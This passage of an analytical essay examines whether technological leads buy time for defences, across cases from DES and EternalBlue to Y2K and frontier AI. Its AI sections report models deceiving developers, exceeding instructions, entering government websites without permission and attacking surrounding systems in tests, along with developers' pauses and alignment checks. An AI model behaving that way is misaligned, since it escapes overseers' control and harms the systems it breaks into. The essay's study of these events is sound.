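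OpenAI also delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it did, meaning that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days of that statement but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

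OpenAI published some evidence that the work had helped. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models a very hard task and tempted them to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says in its safety overview that it also introduced an alignment check that models must pass before staff can use them. These were mostly OpenAI's own tests, and a model may behave differently outside them.

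The improvement did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had "high levels of deception" in the company's view and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

 

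Persistence seems to have caused part of the problem. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when blocked is more useful, but it is also more likely to get around a restriction. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, since OpenAI did not learn from weeks of safety work on one model how to make the next one safe.

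The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Other restrictions that month had nothing to do with safety. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. The company also kept releasing models. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1.

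OpenAI had no clear lead, since it had been close behind Anthropic in hacking ability in April. In August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Days later, OpenAI announced it was pausing some work. The race model predicts that a company in OpenAI's position will take few precautions unless hostility is low, but OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a finished model.

One explanation is that an unsafe model was already hurting its developer, regardless of who was ahead. The model had broken into another company's systems, and several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pauses also caused fairly little disruption. Most of the training affected by the first pause stopped for two weeks, and customers could already use GPT-6 Astra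 when OpenAI cancelled its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1.

This is evidence that a developer will give up weeks, but weaker evidence that it will give up the months in Greenblatt's plans. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a company to check its own models' alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

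### Limits that every developer would share

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants rules that would stop careful companies from falling behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. If every developer stopped at the same point, none would need a lead to have time for safety work.

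The proposal needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

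In the race model, that kind of knowledge can increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Publishing the figures is therefore a gamble that developers will agree on limits before the information makes them race harder.

Anthropic accepted part of the idea. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool but thinks it is a poor limit by itself. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model many of its most useful skills, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement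 learning.

The size of this loophole is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so advances that now take a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly, because developers under a limit would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

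Nobody has settled how to enforce a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it or what would happen if one did not. Anthropic offers a partial answer on checking in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. It also proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

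Companies that agree to a shared limit would also still use up their lead over everyone else. *Slowing AI* makes this point about a temporary ban on the largest training runs, which would stop the leading developers while the others caught up. Z.ai needed less than five months to match Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can commit Z.ai to a limit.

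## What predicts that defences get built in time

The nine leads ran from almost nothing to at least 16 years, and a long one did not guarantee a finished defence.

| Case | Length of lead | What the leader knew | What it did with the time | In place at the end | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Near zero, though Britain held back for over a year | By October 1942, that Germany understood the method | Kept quiet and improved its radar | Some of the newer radar | Confused controllers in 1944, little damage |
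| Atomic bomb | 4 years | That the monopoly would end, probably in 1953 | Sought international control, kept secrets, built bombs | Test detection, but hardly any radar or civil defence | No nuclear attack, but a bolder Stalin |
| DES | At least 16 years | How the attack worked | Strengthened DES and told nobody | Protection in every copy of DES, none in other ciphers | DES held, several other ciphers fell |
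| EternalBlue | About 5 years | That a leak could cause havoc | Spied with it | No patch at the theft; at most 44% of English GP practices patched when WannaCry struck | Over 200,000 computers hit |
| Post-quantum encryption | 30 years' warning, then a new lead of unknown length | That quantum computers would break public-key encryption | Wrote standards and began installing them | Key agreement for much of the web, few signatures | Lead still running |
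| Deepfakes | 6 months for GPT-2, almost none for voice cloning | That people might misuse the models | Studied misuse, built a detector, warned banks | A detector too weak to work alone | Fraud and sexual images, few election fakes |
| DNA screening | No true lead, ten months of secrecy | That redesigned toxins got past the software | Repaired the software with suppliers | Tools that caught 97% on average, but not at every supplier | No known attack |
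| Mythos Preview | 143 days | That rivals would soon catch up | Searched for flaws with partners | About 9% of reported open-source flaws marked fixed | Serious flaws, no collapse in two months |
| Developers' own safety | About a year for GPT-4, none clear in 2026 | That models could behave dangerously | Months of work on GPT-4, pauses of weeks in 2026 | Better refusals, but no method that worked for the next model | A break-in and a cancelled model |

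Several rows include both a success and a failure, so a fair test of any predictor has to compare individual defences as well as whole cases.

### Who has to make the repair

The best-supported predictor is whether the defender controls the thing that needs repair. IBM designed DES, so it could strengthen the cipher before selling any copies. The US government owned its nuclear weapons and ordered locks for those in Europe within a few years of a clear warning. Mozilla could patch Firefox and send the update straight to users. By contrast, the NSA could not patch Windows, and OpenAI could not change how banks identify callers.

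Controlling a technology doesn't guarantee that its owner will want to build defences or know how to. The US Navy refused comparable locks until the 1990s. Germany ran its own radar, but Göring restricted work on protecting it. OpenAI had full control of GPT-6.1 Astra, but weeks of safety work on the previous model did not make Astra fit to release.

Defences also tend to get built in time when few parties have to act, but this predictor is less reliable. A handful of companies repaired the DNA screening software in ten months, while the volunteers who maintain open-source code could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. Yet five large platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of AI-generated test posts, and in 1946 disagreement between two governments was enough to prevent international control of atomic energy. It seems to matter more whether each party can act without waiting for the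 others. Google could upgrade Chrome by itself, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its weapons programme first. Even a company that can act alone may hesitate. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that unclear regulation can discourage organisations from adopting AI defences because they fear breaking a rule.

### A ready defence and a reason to use it

When a defence already exists, nobody has to spend time building it. In December 2026 the NSA could tell agencies to install new encryption because NIST had published the standards two years earlier. But adopting an existing defence takes just as long. Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry, and most English GP practices had not installed it when the attack began. Calling back on a known number, a defence about as old as the telephone, could have stopped the fraud at Fideuram. Where no defence exists, as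 with the atomic bomb, extra years may not produce a usable one.

Having no interest in keeping a weakness open seems almost necessary for a leader to build defences in time, but it is far from enough. The NSA, which gained from reading other people's messages, pressed for a shorter DES key and kept EternalBlue secret. The Microsoft researchers who got toxins past DNA screening had nothing to gain from the gap and worked to close it. The NSA's help with the DES tables doesn't fit this pattern, although accounts differ on how much it helped. A leader with nothing to gain from a weakness can also fail, as OpenAI did when it tried to build a reliable detector for GPT-2.

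A leader may even benefit from investing in defence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a marathon in which accidents and misuse slow the runners. A firm or country that limits this damage could overtake one that deployed the technology first. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit the argument, since its own models had broken into another company's systems. But the argument depends on the leader bearing the damage. WannaCry used an exploit developed by the NSA, yet it disrupted hospitals that the agency did not run.

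### Deadlines and the year-2000 repairs

None of the nine leads had an end date that everyone knew in advance. Officials and companies set their own deadlines, but these often slipped, as with hospitals' move off Windows XP, the US policy on DNA screening and Anthropic's publication of serious flaws.

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The danger had a fixed date and no adversary, and it affected organisations all over the world. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how pressure reached company boards. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks whose systems could not handle cards that expired in 2000. Better tools also cut the cost of repairs to a few cents per line of code, when experts had expected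 it to exceed $4 by 1998.

This is the best evidence that a defence can succeed even when a great many people have to act. Each organisation expected to suffer from its own failures, and many faced an auditor who could cause them trouble before anything failed.

They may not have needed to spend so much. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put the worldwide bill at $200 billion, half of it American, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Other estimates reach $500 billion. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and many small businesses did little, but neither suffered much. Many organisations had also started their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious trouble. Quiggin would have kept the expensive checks for the few systems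 that could never stop, and repaired the others when they failed. Managers had little reason to suggest this, because they would be blamed for any failure if they recommended waiting, but could credit a full check if nothing went wrong.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged the spending necessary, though Slate complains that it avoided looking deeply into the question. The committee was surprised by how little disruption occurred abroad. It suggested that late starters had borrowed American tools and made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, and that some had turned their clocks back.

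Thomas gives figures that weaken the Italian example. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on the Y2K problem, half the American figure of $195, so it had not ignored the problem. Some dangers were real. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 as a test, they shut the reactor down. One error that nobody caught gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Thomas led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte and Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1999, so each had a position to defend. Quiggin seems right about small firms and simple equipment. The Senate committee's own report put the failure rate of chips built into machines at 0.001%, after forecasts of 2–3%. The case for waiting is much weaker for hospitals and power stations.

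It is weaker still against an attacker. A payroll program that misreads a date will fail and somebody will correct it, but a criminal looks for machines that nobody has repaired and can attack thousands of them on the same day.

### Demonstrations, shocks and voters

Demonstrating a danger does most to get defences built when the people who see it can act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to new encryption by years after their models found weaknesses in the old kind. A journalist demonstrated the danger of voice cloning just as clearly when he used a cloned voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, but banks kept their voice checks.

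People also have to agree on what a demonstration means. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that AI developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. The resulting disagreement can block joint action. The secret findings about encryption create a similar problem, because most people who must act on them cannot examine them.

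Actual harm persuades more people and is a good sign that somebody will build a defence, but it usually comes too late for the defence to be ready in time. Five of the seven nuclear measures came after a shock, and the White House published its rules on software flaws six months after WannaCry. By then the leads had ended.

Elections may help explain why governments wait. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party across 3,141 US counties and county equivalents in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so the result does not simply reflect lasting differences between counties, such as how often they flood or how they usually vote. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's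 party about 0.8 percentage points, though relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Prevention was much better value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1% more spending on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. In millions of dollars, the saving for each dollar spent was

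$$\frac{0.00105 \times 47{,}000}{0.01 \times 670} \approx 7.4.$$

Savings in later years bring the total to about $15. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving within one cycle. It is also an average, so the next dollar will save less if officials fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

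Voters may care more about preparedness than this implies. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparedness than legislators tend to assume. Both results could be true, since people can favour flood defences without changing their vote over them. The findings apply most directly to defences that need public money, such as radar stations or stocks of masks. They may understate how hard it is to get these defences built, because voters can learn from repeated floods, whereas a technological lead usually happens once.

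### Whether a longer lead helps

The length of a lead does not, by itself, reliably predict whether defences get built in time. Every copy of DES was protected during a lead of at least 16 years, while nobody outside the NSA had a defence against EternalBlue after about five years. Yet the DNA screening repair took only ten months. It is better to compare defences against the same danger, because they had the same time available.

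| Danger | Defence further ahead | Defence further behind | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Detecting tests | National radar network | The air force could act alone, but the radar needed money from Congress |
| Broken public-key encryption | Key agreement in browsers | Website certificates | Browser makers could upgrade without waiting for everyone else |
| Redesigned toxins | Better screening software | Screening by every supplier | Many suppliers had no duty to screen |
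| AI-found software flaws | Patches for Firefox | Patches for volunteer projects | Mozilla had paid engineers |

The length of the lead cannot explain any of these differences. It still limits what defenders can do, because even a willing company needs time to write and test a patch. Extra months help most once people have started to install a defence, and do little before then. If thieves had taken EternalBlue a year later, the NSA would probably have spent that year spying with it.

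Planners must also estimate how long a lead will last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, finds that a lead gives time to respond because a follower must first close the gap. A follower that relies little on diffusion closes it faster, probably because one that mostly copies has less left to copy as it catches up, while one that does its own research can keep advancing.

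### When attack and defence both grow

Better tools for both sides can change how much a defence is worth. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, while the defender finds and patches *D*, and each searches at random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

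$$A\times\frac{N-D}{N}.$$

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that still work. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none.

The same thing happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, in which small armies leave gaps in the front and large ones fill them. They list four conditions that together are enough to produce the reversal, although it can also happen without them. The conditions are that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, that full cover stops an attack at that point, that lower spending leaves gaps to exploit, and that a breakthrough at one point is enough to do real damage. Missile defence is a likely exception, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a complete barrier.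 If an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting, two missiles get through on average. With 100 of each, 20 get through.

The software model assumes that the defender patches every flaw it finds, but patching was the step that stalled in 2026. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, but the defender patches only 12% of those it finds, the rate in Anthropic's November figures for reported open-source flaws. The attacker then has about 80 usable flaws, instead of the nine it would have if the defender patched everything it found. At that patching rate, better search tools keep helping the attacker until both sides find every flaw. They start to help the defender only if it patches more than half of what it finds.

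Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, gives another reason why defenders may never reach the later stage. The most capable AI models can be expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford to search its whole system, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Cost could be an obstacle for a hospital that has to pay for its own search, though it was not the main one for open-source software in 2026, where Anthropic found more flaws than people could check. In the defender's favour, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and once the defender patches a flaw that both have found, the attacker can no longer use it.

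### What nine cases cannot settle

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven predictors. If each predictor is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and some predictors nearly always occur together. For example, a leader that controls a product usually needs few others to act. The cases are also not independent, because the NSA plays a large part in three of them, so one agency's habits strongly influence the overall pattern.

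The cases are also skewed towards dangers that became public. GCHQ hid its work on public-key encryption for 24 years, and other agencies may still be hiding leads. Some dangers may have left no trace because somebody fixed them quietly. Hindsight also makes the judgements less reliable, because a defence that eventually worked can look as though it was available all along.

The hardest question is what would have happened without the lead. Britain already had 10-centimetre radar in 1942, IBM had commercial reasons to strengthen DES, and researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos Preview. The year-2000 problem offers a better comparison because countries prepared for the same date to different degrees, but experts still disagree about what the preparation achieved.

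### A forecast for a six-month lead

Suppose an AI company discovers that its unreleased model can get past the login of a popular remote-access program. The company expects criminals to have an equally good model in six months. It has no use for the flaw and reports it to the program's maker. Confirming the danger takes a month and writing a patch takes another, which leaves four months to install it.

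In the first hypothetical case, three cloud firms run the program for all its users. Each firm has skilled staff and a 60% chance of installing the patch in any month when it has not already done so. Each has a 97% chance of finishing within four months. If the firms work independently, the chance that all three finish in that time is about 93%.

If 6,000 factories, clinics and town councils ran their own copies, and a quarter of those still without the patch installed it each month, 44% would have it after two months. That equals the upper limit on the share of English GP practices that were patched when WannaCry struck. After four months, 68% would have the patch and about 1,900 operators would not.

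| Length of lead | Chance that all three firms finish | Share of 6,000 operators with the patch | Operators still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59% | 44% | 3,400 |
| 6 months | 93% | 68% | 1,900 |
| 8 months | 99% | 82% | 1,100 |

Both forecasts are probably optimistic. The best-organised operators tend to install a patch first, so the pace of installation would slow. The repair itself might take longer, as it did for DNA screening, and a ten-month repair would leave even the three cloud firms exposed. The lead could also end early. If criminals took six months on average but might succeed at any time, as in Commey's model, they would have a 28% chance of catching up before the patch existed.

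Faster installation would help the 6,000 operators more than a slightly longer lead. Two extra months would protect about 800 more of them. If half of the remaining operators installed the patch each month instead of a quarter, only 375 would still be exposed after the original six months. At a quarter a month, the lead would have to last almost a year to protect as many. The maker might speed up installation by switching on automatic updates or sending engineers to help.
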